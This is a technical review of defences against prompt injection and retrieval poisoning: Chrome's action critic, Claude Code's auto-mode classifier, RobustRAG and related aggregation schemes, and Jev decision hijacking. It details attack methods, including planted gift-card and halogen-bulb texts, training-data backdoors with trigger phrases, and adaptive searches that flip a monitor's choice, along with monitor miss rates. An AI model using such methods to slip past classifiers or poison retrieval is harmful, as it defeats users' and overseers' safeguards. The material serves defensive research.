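Google's Chrome browser, like GRACE, checks each action just before it happens, but its checker does not see the web page, whereas GRACE's guard may draw on outside text. Chrome's checker vets the actions of an agent, built on Google's Gemini models, that can open pages, click and type for the user. Google launched this feature, called auto browse, for paying subscribers in the US in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Chrome AI agent is supposed to book trips*. *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it had reached India by October.

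*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) introduces the checker as the *User Alignment Critic*, a separate Gemini model partly inspired by the Dual LLM pattern and CaMeL. Unlike the planners in those designs, Chrome's planning model reads each page before it chooses the next action, and Parker calls it inherently vulnerable to prompt injection.

### When the critic runs

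The critic runs after the planner has chosen an action and before the browser carries it out. It compares metadata describing the proposed action with the user's stated goal, and can only approve or reject the action. Google withholds the page so that text on it can't manipulate the critic directly. Parker concedes that this leaves the critic with less context, but argues that its job is simpler than the planner's.

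When the critic rejects an action, it sends feedback to the planner, which has to find another way. If this keeps failing, the planner can return control to the user. As Parker describes it, that last step depends on the planner, which an injection may have taken over, so a rejection counter in ordinary code would be more dependable.

### Limits on sites, and questions to the user

A second safeguard restricts where the agent can act. Browsers separate websites by *origin*, which is roughly the site's address without the part that identifies a page. Chrome's design gives each task one list of origins that the agent may only read and another where it may also click and type. If a user wants the ingredients of a recipe delivered, the recipe site could go on the first list and the supermarket on the second. A gating function, which also doesn't see web content, decides which sites belong to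 the task, and the planner can't add a site without the function's approval. Google started with a simpler version that tracks only the second list.

Since web addresses can carry private data out, ordinary code restricts the addresses that the model writes to known, public ones.

Chrome also asks the user before the agent opens any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical information, and before signing in with a saved password, which the model never receives. For purchases, payments and messages, Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause", since recognising such a step depends partly on a model. Another model scans every page for injections while the planner works, and can block actions based on what it finds.

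### Buying a T-shirt

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a plain blue T-shirt from a particular shop for at most $25, but someone has planted an instruction in a product review to buy a gift card instead. Parker illustrates the critic with a T-shirt purchase but doesn't work through an attack, so the results below are what the design should produce.

| Proposed step | Main check | Expected result |
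|---|---|---|
| Open the shop | relevance of the site | allowed |
| Act on the product page, including the planted review | injection scan | blocked if the scan recognises the attack |
| Open an unrelated gift card site | relevance of the site | refused |
| Add one of the shop's own gift cards to the cart | critic | rejected, if the description identifies the item |
| Add the blue T-shirt, after the critic's feedback | critic | approved |
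| Pay | confirmation by the user | the user can inspect the cart |

The site limits don't stop the agent from buying the shop's own gift card, because the shop is a permitted site. COBRA had the same problem when its limits named only the permitted sites. Chrome needs the critic for this case, and the critic's input must include what the agent is putting in the cart.

### Who writes the description

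Google hasn't said which fields the metadata contains. Chromium (2025), the open-source project behind Chrome, publishes a format for the actions an agent can request. The format gives some idea of what the metadata could include, but it doesn't show how much of that information reaches the critic.

| Action | What the request specifies | Room for free text |
|---|---|---|
| Click | an element's number or its coordinates, which button, how many clicks | none in these fields |
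| Type | the target, the text, whether to press Enter | the text |
| Choose from a menu | the target and the option's value | the value |
| Open a page | the web address | the address |
| Use a tool provided by a page | the tool's name and its inputs | both |

An attacker who controls the planner can influence all of these values. The numbers in a click can't carry an instruction, but the critic can't tell from "element 214" whether the button buys a T-shirt or a gift card. Adding the button's label would help, but the label comes from the website, so the critic receives either a little web text or very little evidence. When the action is typing, the typed text may matter most, and a planner that has read a malicious page may have copied the text from it.

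Parker writes that the critic sees no "unfiltered" untrustworthy content and can't be poisoned "directly" from the web, which doesn't rule out web text that has passed through the planner. If the metadata includes such text, the critic has the same problem as a model that decides from a summary. We can't judge how much protection the filtering adds without knowing what it removes.

The critic can miss a harmful action even when the description is accurate, if the action is of the expected kind. "Add a blue T-shirt to the cart" fits the request whether the shirt costs $20 or $60, so the critic would need the price to tell the difference. A reply to the right person can contain something the user wanted to keep private, and to catch that the critic would need information about which details are confidential.

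Vague requests make this worse. If the user asks the agent to work through an online to-do list, the critic doesn't know which tasks are on the list, so it can't reliably tell a real task from one an attacker added.

### No figures from Google

Google tests the agent with automatically generated malicious sites. Parker says engineers use the attack success rates from these tests to guide their work, but reports neither those rates nor how often the critic rejects harmless actions. In *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (August 2026) again describes a critic that analyses only metadata and says it vetoes a hijacked agent's action "instantly", but adds no measurements. Google offers up to $20,000 to researchers who demonstrate a breach of the agent's security boundaries, which may reveal weaknesses but doesn't show how many attacks the critic stops.

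### What Claude Code's checker reads

Anthropic has published error rates for a similar checker in Claude Code, its programming agent. Claude Code used to ask for approval before running commands or changing files, and users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. *Auto mode*, introduced in 2026, leaves most of these decisions to a *classifier*, a second model that allows or blocks an action before it runs. The classifier checks most shell commands and web requests, but normally doesn't check file reads or edits to files within the project.

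| Part of the session | Does the classifier receive it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The user's messages | yes | they show what the user authorised |
| The agent's commands and other tool calls | yes | they show what the agent is about to do |
| The agent's explanations, including its descriptions of tool calls | no | they could talk the classifier into a bad decision |
| Tool results, such as files and web pages | no | hostile text enters through them |

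In Anthropic's example, a file contains an instruction for the agent to send the project's secret settings to a web address for validation. The classifier is given the agent's command but not the file. It can still block the command because it would send secrets to an outside address, which the user didn't ask for.

The missing results matter more when the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID. The classifier can't determine whether the agent found it in a query or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation because leaving out the results helps the classifier resist injections.

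As in Chrome, the checker reads text that an exposed model wrote, and a shell command is free text. Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge a command by what it would do, whatever its wording suggests. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to assess the script. A separate probe scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything suspicious, to keep the agent from following injected instructions and proposing a harmful command.

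### How often it is wrong

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second rechecks whatever the first flagged, reasoning step by step.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
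| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action exceeds what the user authorised, with no attacker involved. The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a loose request as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the branch's history.

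A blocked action doesn't end the session. The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the system brings in the user. This limit is needed because each further attempt raises the chance that one gets through. If three different attempts to leak data each had an independent 5.7% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed 16% of the time. In practice the attempts would probably be similar, which should lower that figure.

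A later evaluation gives little evidence of how well the classifier works, because the models resisted nearly all of the attacks without it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. With permission checks switched off, the average success rate was still only 0.09%.

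In another Anthropic experiment relevant to Chrome's confirmations, researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and showed it to 1,053 paid testers. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. They may have cared less about the outcome because they weren't working on their own projects. Chrome also asks less often and at more important moments, so users may check more carefully. Claude Code users, for example, reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Still, a user who approves the payment page without checking it would also miss the gift card.

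### Less to read, less to go on

The cost of withholding context can be stated exactly. Let m be the share of harmful actions that a checker lets through and f the share of harmless ones that it blocks. For every possible checker,

m + f ≥ 1 − TV

where TV is the total variation distance used earlier for trusted and untrusted text, here measured between the descriptions of harmful actions and those of harmless ones. Suppose 30% of harmful purchases have descriptions indistinguishable from those of honest purchases, and the other 70% are always recognisable. TV is then 0.7, and a checker that never blocks an honest purchase must let at least 30% of the harmful ones through.

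Removing information from the descriptions can never increase TV, so an ideal checker would read everything. A language model is not an ideal checker, because a page or a persuasive agent can mislead it. When Anthropic also gave its classifier the agent's explanations and the tool results, it did worse on the overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that the longer transcript was harder to read and made the agent's own account more likely to influence the decision. The classifier had the fewest misses when it saw only the tool calls, without even the user's messages, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

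More context did help when it described the environment. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real programming sessions, and Anthropic responded by strengthening the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains uncommitted work. The share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

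The source of such facts matters as much as their number. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks for uncommitted work before a command that would discard it, and gives the classifier the result. The agent doesn't write this result, which leaves almost no room for an attacker's text. Chrome could similarly use ordinary code to read the total from the checkout page and pass it to the critic as a number. A hijacked planner then couldn't misstate the price, although a dishonest shop still could.

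Whether a repository is public is harder to establish this way. When Claude Code itself sends the request to the classifier, the classifier reads the agent's lookup command but not the result, so it generally assumes that a repository is private unless the address or the user indicates otherwise. This matters because an upload that is routine for a private repository can be a leak if the repository is public. Companies can list their trusted repositories and services in Claude Code's settings. According to Anthropic, the classifier ignores these entries in a project's own settings files, because a downloaded project could otherwise grant itself permissions. It does read the project's CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent, so a team that accepts code from outsiders has to review changes to that file as carefully as changes to its security settings.

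Sometimes the agent can put the missing evidence into the action. If it tries to delete a folder whose path is stored in a variable, and the classifier can't see the variable's value, the classifier blocks the command. The agent can try again with the full path written out, which lets the classifier judge what the command would delete without reading any of the files that led the agent to issue it.

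## Reading retrieved documents separately and combining the answers

Chrome's critic can work without the web page because it only judges an action, but a system that answers questions from documents has to read them. It can read them separately, so that each document affects only one of several draft answers, and then combine the drafts in a way that limits any single document's influence on the final answer.

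Most such systems use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). A program called the retriever converts the question and every text in a collection into lists of numbers, then selects the texts whose numbers are most similar to the question's. A language model reads those texts and the question, then writes the answer. Google's AI Overviews and the search engine Perplexity work this way.

### Why a planted passage needs no instruction

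Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant which type of bulb a lamp with a plastic shade takes. The correct answer is LED, but someone who sells halogen bulbs has put up a web page that says halogen. The page contains no instructions to the model, so a filter that looks for injected instructions finds nothing. A model that repeats the claim is answering from the retrieved text, as RAG is designed to do.

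The seller's page works only if the retriever selects it and the model answers "halogen" after reading it. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) wrote each planted text in two parts, one for each condition. Their attacker couldn't read the collection or query the model that answered the questions. With five planted texts per question in a collection of about 2.7 million texts, Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer to 97 of 100 questions.

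That figure is weaker evidence about a single planted passage than it seems, because the system retrieved only five passages per question and on average about 96% of them came from the attacker. Planted instructions were less effective in the same test, at 62%, partly because the retriever selected fewer of them.

*PoisonedRAG* used five planted texts per question. The later *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses one, and reports that the attack still works on several datasets. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested two small open models without a defence, with one planted passage in every ten. On short-answer questions, false content succeeded in 37% to 80% of cases, and an injected instruction in 66% to 97%. These were strong attacks, because each planted passage repeated its message ten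 times.

One response is to retrieve more passages, so that planted ones make up a smaller share. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compares this with other defences, using up to 50 passages per question. Adding more texts to the collection may also help. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) cites a benchmark that found 13 attacks less effective against expanded collections. If the halogen seller has five pages and the retriever returns 50, only a tenth of the passages are false. But the model still reads all 50 in one prompt, so an injected instruction on one page can control the whole answer.

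### One answer per passage

RobustRAG, a system proposed by Xiang and colleagues, prevents this by *isolating* the passages. The model answers the question ten times, each time with only one of the ten passages in its prompt. An injection can control the answer drawn from its own passage but can't affect the other nine. The system then *aggregates* the ten answers using one of three methods.

For multiple-choice questions, it takes a majority vote. Each reading produces one of the given options, so this is the kind of narrow channel described earlier, and ordinary code can count the votes.

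Free-text answers are harder to count, because "LED" and "It takes an LED bulb" are the same answer in different words. *Keyword aggregation* extracts the informative words and phrases from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. Repeating a word within an answer doesn't raise its count. The system keeps the words whose count reaches

μ = min(αn, β)

where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know", and α and β are settings that the designer chooses. The model then writes the final answer from the question and the surviving words, without seeing any passage. A poisoned passage can therefore put its own words in front of the final model only if enough other answers contain them too. If the attacker controls enough passages to reach the threshold, a whole phrase can get through, and phrases are free text.

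*Decoding aggregation* combines the readings while the model is writing. For each next token, the model assigns every candidate a probability in each of the ten readings, and the system adds up each candidate's probabilities. Since a probability can't exceed 1, a poisoned passage can add at most 1 to any candidate's total. When the two leading candidates are too close, the system can fall back on the token the model would choose without any documents. This method suits longer answers, where keyword extraction loses too much, but it needs access to the model's probabilities at every step.

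### Two poisoned passages, then six

Suppose the retriever returns ten pages about the lamp. The halogen seller controls two of them, and the other eight say LED. The model gives "LED" a probability of 0.9 and "halogen" 0.05 after reading an honest page, and gives "halogen" a probability of 1 after reading a poisoned one. The last column shows the result if the seller controls six pages instead of two.

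| Method | Two poisoned, eight honest | Six poisoned, four honest |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | LED wins 8 to 2 | halogen wins 6 to 4 |
| Keywords, threshold 2 | both words survive | both words survive |
| Keywords, threshold 3 | only "LED" survives | both words survive |
| Summed probabilities | LED wins 7.2 to 2.4 | halogen wins 6.2 to 3.6 |

Xiang and colleagues' default for short answers is α = 0.2 and β = 3, which gives a threshold of 2 when all ten readings produce an answer, so two matching false answers are enough to meet it. The final model then receives "halogen" and "LED" in alphabetical order, without the counts showing that eight readings produced "LED" and two produced "halogen". Raising α to 0.3 lifts the threshold to 3 and removes "halogen", but a higher threshold also removes more correct words when genuine pages use different wording.

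If six of the ten pages are poisoned, the false answer, "halogen", has more support than the true one, "LED". No threshold helps, because any that removes "halogen" also removes "LED". A careful person who had only these ten pages would probably choose "halogen" too.

An attacker may not need six pages. If six of the eight honest pages never mention bulbs, the model should answer "I don't know" for each of them, which leaves two votes for LED and two for halogen. Questions that few pages answer are therefore the easiest targets. The vote also counts each page as an independent source, even though one seller can run six websites.

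### What the certificate promises

Xiang and colleagues also calculate how RobustRAG would do against the worst possible attack. The attacker may know everything about the system, including the model's weights and the user's question, and may write anything in up to k′ passages. For a majority vote, the calculation is simple. Take the honest passages that remain after the attack and count their votes. The winner is safe if

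votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > k′

If two of the pages about the lamp are poisoned, LED leads by 8 to 0 among the honest pages, and the attacker's two votes can't overturn that lead. If six are poisoned, LED leads by only 4 to 0, and the attacker's six votes can overturn it.

For keywords, the calculation sorts the words into three groups: those that will survive whatever the attacker does, those that can't survive, and those whose survival the attacker can decide. The researchers then have the model answer using the first group plus every possible combination of words from the third, and keep the worst result. If the third group has more than 15 words, they stop and count the question as unprotected. *Certified accuracy* is the share of questions for which even the worst answer is correct.

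These are the results for the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 with ten passages, on 100 questions from each dataset.

| Questions | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG method | RobustRAG, no attack | Certified for one poisoned passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 79% | majority vote | 78% | 69% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 61% | keywords | 64% | 34% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 61% | decoding | 61% | 31% |
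| Natural Questions, short answers | 57% | keywords | 56% | 31% |
| Natural Questions, short answers | 57% | decoding | 53% | 36% |

Ordinary RAG has a certified accuracy of zero, since one passage can control its answer. RobustRAG's guarantee is strongest for multiple choice, where answers from the separate readings can't differ in wording. For short answers, it covers only about a third of the questions. *RAGSentinel* (2026), a paper on a later defence, describes RobustRAG as proving that accurate responses "are always returned" when the number of malicious documents is limited. This overstates the result, because the proof applies only to the certified questions.

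The system may do better in practice than the certificate guarantees. The keyword method still got 64% of RealtimeQA's short-answer questions right under the two attacks that the researchers ran. A stronger attack might lower this, but not below 34%. Calculating the guarantee requires clean passages and the correct answer, so researchers can do it on a test set, but a working assistant can't use it to tell a customer whether the answer about the bulb is safe.

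Certified accuracy falls as the attacker controls more passages. With Mistral-7B, another small open model, it stays above 50% on multiple-choice questions when three passages in ten are poisoned. In the short-answer test, it reaches zero when five in ten are poisoned. It's also lower if the attacker can edit pages that the retriever already selects, because edits can erase the best evidence, whereas new pages push out the lowest-ranked results. When the attacker controlled one passage in ten, allowing edits reduced Mistral's certified accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 71% to 59%.

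RobustRAG took only 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG to answer, despite reading ten passages separately, because each prompt is short. It is harder to avoid losing answers that depend on combined evidence. If one page gives a lamp's model number and another lists the bulbs for each model, neither page alone shows which bulb fits the lamp. Reading several passages together helps, but ten passages in groups of up to three make only four groups, so one poisoned passage spoils a quarter of the answers instead of a tenth.

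### Later ways of finding the majority

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) object in *ReliabilityRAG* that RobustRAG throws away too much information when it reduces answers to keywords or probabilities. Their system also produces one answer per passage, but uses these answers only to decide which passages to trust. A separate model checks each pair of answers for contradictions, and ordinary code finds the largest group of passages whose answers are compatible. In a tie, the code prefers higher-ranked pages, which are usually harder for an attacker to get into. The language model then reads the full text of the chosen passages.

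If the comparisons were always right, this would remove every poisoned passage as long as fewer than half were poisoned. With imperfect comparisons, Shen and colleagues' proof allows for up to a fifth of the passages being poisoned, provided the error rates are low enough, and the risk shrinks as the number of passages grows. Two halogen pages in ten are just within that limit, but a proof about large numbers of passages gives little assurance for ten. The comparison model is about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% on one designed to be difficult.

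The final model in Shen and colleagues' system also rereads the original text of all the chosen passages in one prompt. A planted page that gives the right answer when read alone would pass the comparison, and any instruction it contained would reach that prompt. They argue that an attack is worthwhile only if it changes the answer, which would cause a contradiction. This argument is less convincing for an instruction that takes effect only when other documents are present.

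Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, consider one model answer per passage too expensive. They turn small combinations of passages into points in a mathematical space, find the tightest cluster that contains more than half of them, and build the model's input from the combination at its centre. Clean combinations must be in the majority:

C(K − ε, n) > ½ C(K, n)

Here K is the number of passages, ε is the number poisoned, n is the size of each combination, and C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n passages from K. If two of ten passages are poisoned, 28 of the 45 possible pairs are clean, so pairs would work, but groups of three would not, because only 56 of 120 are clean. If six are poisoned, only six of the 45 pairs are clean.

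Tan and colleagues report a 1% attack success rate and 71% accuracy on questions from Microsoft's MS MARCO dataset when 20% of the retrieved passages are poisoned. Unlike RobustRAG's guarantee, theirs limits how far poisoned passages can shift the combined input, but a small shift could still change the answer. They designed the method to resist false content rather than injected instructions.

### A gate before the model reads

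All these methods require most of the passages they receive to be free of manipulation. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) also describes defences that act earlier, during retrieval or ranking. One is a gate that removes suspicious pages before they reach the answering model.

Ghadamyari and Habibi (2026), in *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution*, built such a gate from Kev-4B, a small open model that writes no text and returns only scores for fixed answers. It reads each page and answers three questions:

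- Does the page give instructions to an AI?
- Is it filler, or written to mislead?
- Is it relevant to the user's question?

The system removes the page if it scores high on either of the first two questions. If the score for instructions is in a middle range, the system keeps the page but asks the answering model to cite a source for every sentence, though nothing checks those citations. The answer about relevance has no effect yet, but the researchers intend to use it for ranking later.

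They tested the gate on forum pages with hidden or visible instructions, using 1,000 questions. The "clean-up" in the table removes hidden parts of the page, normalises unusual characters and asks for citations. The last column covers harmless pages that contain instructions for human readers.

| Defence | Successful injections | Harmless instruction pages dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Only a warning in the prompt | 27.9% | none |
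| Gate alone | 16.8% | 2.2% |
| Clean-up alone | 13.6% | none |
| Clean-up and gate | 5.7% | 2.2% |
| Clean-up and a stricter gate | 2.9% | 27.4% |

The 2.2% is four pages out of 186. The stricter gate halves the remaining attacks but drops more than a quarter of these harmless pages, which would be a poor trade-off for a shop whose best sources are assembly guides. With the clean-up and the ordinary gate, almost all the hidden instructions fail, but visible ones still succeed 25% of the time.

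Removing invisible characters during the clean-up made some attacks more successful. These attacks scatter the characters through the instruction, which also confuses the answering model, so only one of 109 such pages succeeded without any defence. After the clean-up removed the characters, 35 succeeded. The stronger 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 followed 57.4% of the instructions, about twice as many as the small Llama model used for the results in the table.

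The pollution test used 200 questions. Each had 10 genuine passages and 20 pieces of clickbait written by a language model, and the answering model received the 10 highest-ranked texts. Without a gate, 92% of the texts it received were clickbait, and its accuracy was 28%, compared with 84% when the pool contained no clickbait.

The gate's position mattered as much as its accuracy. When it checked only the top ten candidates, it removed nearly all the fakes but left an average of 0.8 texts per question, and answer accuracy was 23%. When it checked all 30 candidates before the ranking, only 0.5% of the texts that reached the model were fake, and answer accuracy was 83%. At a somewhat more lenient setting, the gate would wrongly drop 1.2% of the genuine passages.

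A gate could also restore the majority that RobustRAG needs. If it removed four of the six halogen pages, LED would lead by four votes to two. But Ghadamyari and Habibi tested theirs on clickbait, and a short page that states the wrong bulb in the style of a manual might not look like filler or a trick. Their design also lets a page through if the gate returns no score, so an attacker could get a page through by making the gate fail on it, much as a customer could gain from making the refund desk's reading model stall.

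### When every reading uses the same model

RobustRAG's certificate covers attackers who know the model's weights, but not attackers who change them, for example by poisoning its training data. All ten readings normally use the same model, so poisoning it could affect all of them.

Suppose each reading has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. At least six of ten will then be wrong on about 0.015% of questions. If the model also has a hidden flaw that makes every reading fail together on a share q of questions, the risk becomes

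P(at least six wrong) = q + (1 − q) × 0.00015

If q is 1%, the risk is also about 1%, roughly 70 times higher than before. More readings would reduce the second term but not the first.

A study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute suggests that planting such a flaw may take few documents. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Some of the training documents contained a trigger phrase followed by random text. After training on 250 of these documents, models of every size produced gibberish when the prompt contained the trigger and wrote normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents.

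The same number of poisoned documents was enough for both the smallest and the largest model, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Because the number needed stays fixed, one person with a website could supply enough of them, whereas an attacker who had to control a fixed percentage would need more documents as models grew.

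The main experiment tested a narrow behaviour, producing gibberish, which is easy to notice. Ten readings full of random words would share no answer, so the assistant would fail to answer the question about the bulb rather than recommend halogen. In smaller experiments, the researchers made a model switch from English to German, and used poisoned fine-tuning data to make models comply with harmful requests after a trigger. They didn't test false answers to particular questions, any RAG system, or whether flaws from the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Further training on clean text weakened the language switch, though the rate varied.

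How many readings fail also depends on where the trigger appears. If it's in the halogen seller's own pages, it affects only the readings of those pages, and the other readings can still outvote them. If it's the name of the lamp, it appears in the customer's question and so in all ten prompts. A certificate computed on other questions doesn't account for this.

Using models from different developers would make a shared failure less likely. It wouldn't rule one out, because developers collect much of their training text from the same public web, and the same 250 pages could end up in more than one model's training data.

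## A decision model that can only choose among given answers

The gate that Ghadamyari and Habibi built uses a *typed decision model*, which answers only with a probability, an option or a score. TypeSafe AI introduced this format commercially with Jev, which it announced on 15 September 2026. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, the company's founder, Almeida (2026), summarises the format as "unstructured state in, typed probabilistic decisions out".

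### Three types of question

A program sends Jev a *state* (text or structured data about a situation) and one or more questions. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* describes three types of question. The examples in the last column come from the refund desk.

| Type | What it asks | What Jev returns | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | which option on a list fits | an option, a probability for each option, a confidence value | Does the customer want a refund, store credit, or is it unclear? |
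| Score | where the state falls on a graded scale | a score, a probability for each level, a confidence value | How bad is the damage, from 0 to 4? |
| Noul | whether a statement is true | a number from 0 to 1 | The customer is asking for a refund. |

A later update, announced in TypeSafe AI's *Jev*, added an experimental fourth type that returns a bounding box, a rectangle marking part of an image.

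TypeSafe also uses refunds as an example. In AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), Jev estimates whether a customer is asking for a refund, and ordinary code checks whether the customer is eligible and applies the refund limit. Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* adds that the program continues only if Jev's confidence is above a threshold, such as 85%.

TypeSafe hasn't published Jev's architecture, but many developers have released open models of the same kind. Rastogi (2026), in *Small Heads, Strong Decisions*, mentions a leaderboard with about 150 of them and explains how several work. A language model reads the state, the question and the options. A small added component, the *readout*, then gives each option k a number z_k, and a standard formula turns these numbers into probabilities:

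p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is a constant called the temperature. With T = 1, the numbers 2, 1 and 0 for "refund", "store credit" and "unclear" become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The formula divides all the probability among the listed options, so the model cannot choose a fourth answer.

Almeida claims that Jev never makes type errors and can't hallucinate. The claim about type errors is credible. In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) made more than 54,000 calls to Jev in their main experiments, and it never returned an action that wasn't on the list. The claim about hallucination is true only in the narrow sense that Jev can't invent a sentence. It can still pick "refund" for a letter that asks for a new lampshade, and Tom's Hardware notes that it is also vulnerable to attacks.

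### Who still reads the letter

The refund program receives a number such as 0.93, which can't contain an instruction, so the software after Jev is safe from free text. Jev is still exposed to free text because it reads the whole letter.

How much this matters depends on what the program does with the answer. If ordinary code combines it with the order history and the refund rules, Jev serves only as the reading model, much like one that fills in typed fields for a separate decision layer. The customer can still cause Jev to return a false value. If Jev instead picks the action that the system carries out, it is both the reading model and the decision layer, so nothing separates the letter from the decision.

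The open models that Rastogi describes put the state and the question into the same prompt, so trusted and untrusted text meet inside one model, which is the weakness that Pant and colleagues analysed. Rastogi's experiments also suggest that a typed decision model is still mostly a language model. Five readouts, the largest with 27 million parameters, reached between 81.3% and 82.0% accuracy on the same small language model. Replacing that 0.6-billion-parameter language model with a 4-billion-parameter one added 4 percentage points, and 11 on datasets the system hadn't trained on. If most of the ability to judge a text comes from the language model, most of the susceptibility to planted text probably does too.

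According to TypeSafe AI, Jev evaluates each question separately, so one answer can't influence another. But the questions share one state, so a single planted sentence can affect every answer.

### Planted text in 510 agent decisions

Wu and Lim measured how often planted text changes Jev's choice. They call the danger *decision hijacking*, in which an attacker's text moves probability towards a listed action that conflicts with the user's task. Their cases come from InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools. They combined 30 attacker goals with 17 user tasks to get 510 cases, and rebuilt each as a single decision that the agent faces just after reading the attacker's text.

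The state had three fields: the user's request, the actions taken so far and the latest tool result. The attacker could change only one slot in the tool result. The request, the earlier actions, and the options with their descriptions and order stayed the same. In the main tests, Jev chose among three actions:

- the one that completed the user's task, usually giving the final answer
- the tool that the agent had just used
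- the tool that the attacker wanted

Without an attack, Jev chose a safe action in all 510 cases. With InjecAgent's original attacks, it chose the attacker's tool in nine cases, or 1.8%, and the average probability of that tool rose by 0.043. A list of eight actions gave similar results.

Familiar signs of an injection made the attacks weaker. InjecAgent has a stronger version of each attack that also tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions. This addition helps against some agents that generate text, but against Jev the stronger version never succeeded and raised the target's average probability by only 0.009. Claims that the planted text was related to the user's task had effects well below 0.02, which Wu and Lim had set in advance as the smallest change of practical interest. A developer who tests a decision model only with obvious override phrases could therefore overestimate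 its safety.

Wu and Lim then gave the attacker access to the probabilities that Jev returned. A program tried 24 more versions of each attack and kept the one that raised the target's probability most. To rule out lucky results, the researchers ran the chosen version five more times and counted a success only if Jev picked the target at least three times.

| Further versions tried | Successful cases | Success rate |
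|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1.8% |
| 8 | 17 | 3.3% |
| 16 | 18 | 3.5% |
| 24 | 18 | 3.5% |

The average of the highest target probability found so far rose from 0.043 to 0.084, and most of that gain came within about eight attempts.

The success rate behind these averages varied widely with the attacker's goal. In 14 of the 18 successful cases, the goal was to have the agent dispatch emergency services. Each goal appears in 17 cases, so the success rate was 82% for this one and 0.8% for the other 29 together. The average therefore understates the risk for an agent that can call an ambulance. A request for emergency help may look more legitimate than a request to transfer money. Because the result rests on so few goals, the 95% confidence interval for the 3.5% runs from 0% to 10%.

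### The margin before the attack

The *decision margin* M is the gap between the two leading options, here the probability of the safe action minus that of the attacker's target. The same shift in probability can reverse a close decision and leave a clear one unchanged. Suppose an attack moves 0.043 from the safe action to the target:

| Decision | Safe action | Attacker's target | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
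| Close, before | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Close, after | 0.477 | 0.503 | −0.026 |
| Clear, before | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Clear, after | 0.857 | 0.093 | 0.764 |

If the target gains δ and the safe action loses the same amount, the margin shrinks by 2δ. The target then wins when

δ > M / 2

For the clear decision, that would take a shift of more than 0.425. An attack needs a larger shift if part of the target's gain comes from a third option, as it did in Wu and Lim's final runs. In those runs, the target gained 0.035 on average compared with the original attacks, while the safe action lost only 0.019.

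The average shift is also a poor guide to any single decision, since a few large shifts can produce the same average as many small ones. Wu and Lim therefore examined the cases in which the adaptive attack succeeded. They measured each margin with the original attack already in place, and grouped the cases by whether the attacker's text was embedded in a larger tool result or made up most of it.

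| Margin before the search | Text embedded in a larger result | Result mostly the attacker's text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or less | 12 of 12 succeeded | 1 of 1 succeeded |
| More than 0.1 | 1 of 468 succeeded | 4 of 29 succeeded |

The top row is weaker evidence than it looks. Nine of the 18 successful attacks already worked before the search began, and such attacks normally have a margin near or below zero. All 13 cases in that row also involve the emergency goal. Wu and Lim present the analysis as exploratory and don't claim that a small margin causes an attack to succeed.

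The four successes in the bottom right are more informative. None involved the emergency goal, and Jev had never picked the target in these cases before the search. Their margins ranged from 0.118 to 0.472, and the attacker had written at least 85% of the characters in the tool result. In such cases, the search raised the target's probability by up to 0.38, enough to overcome a wide margin.

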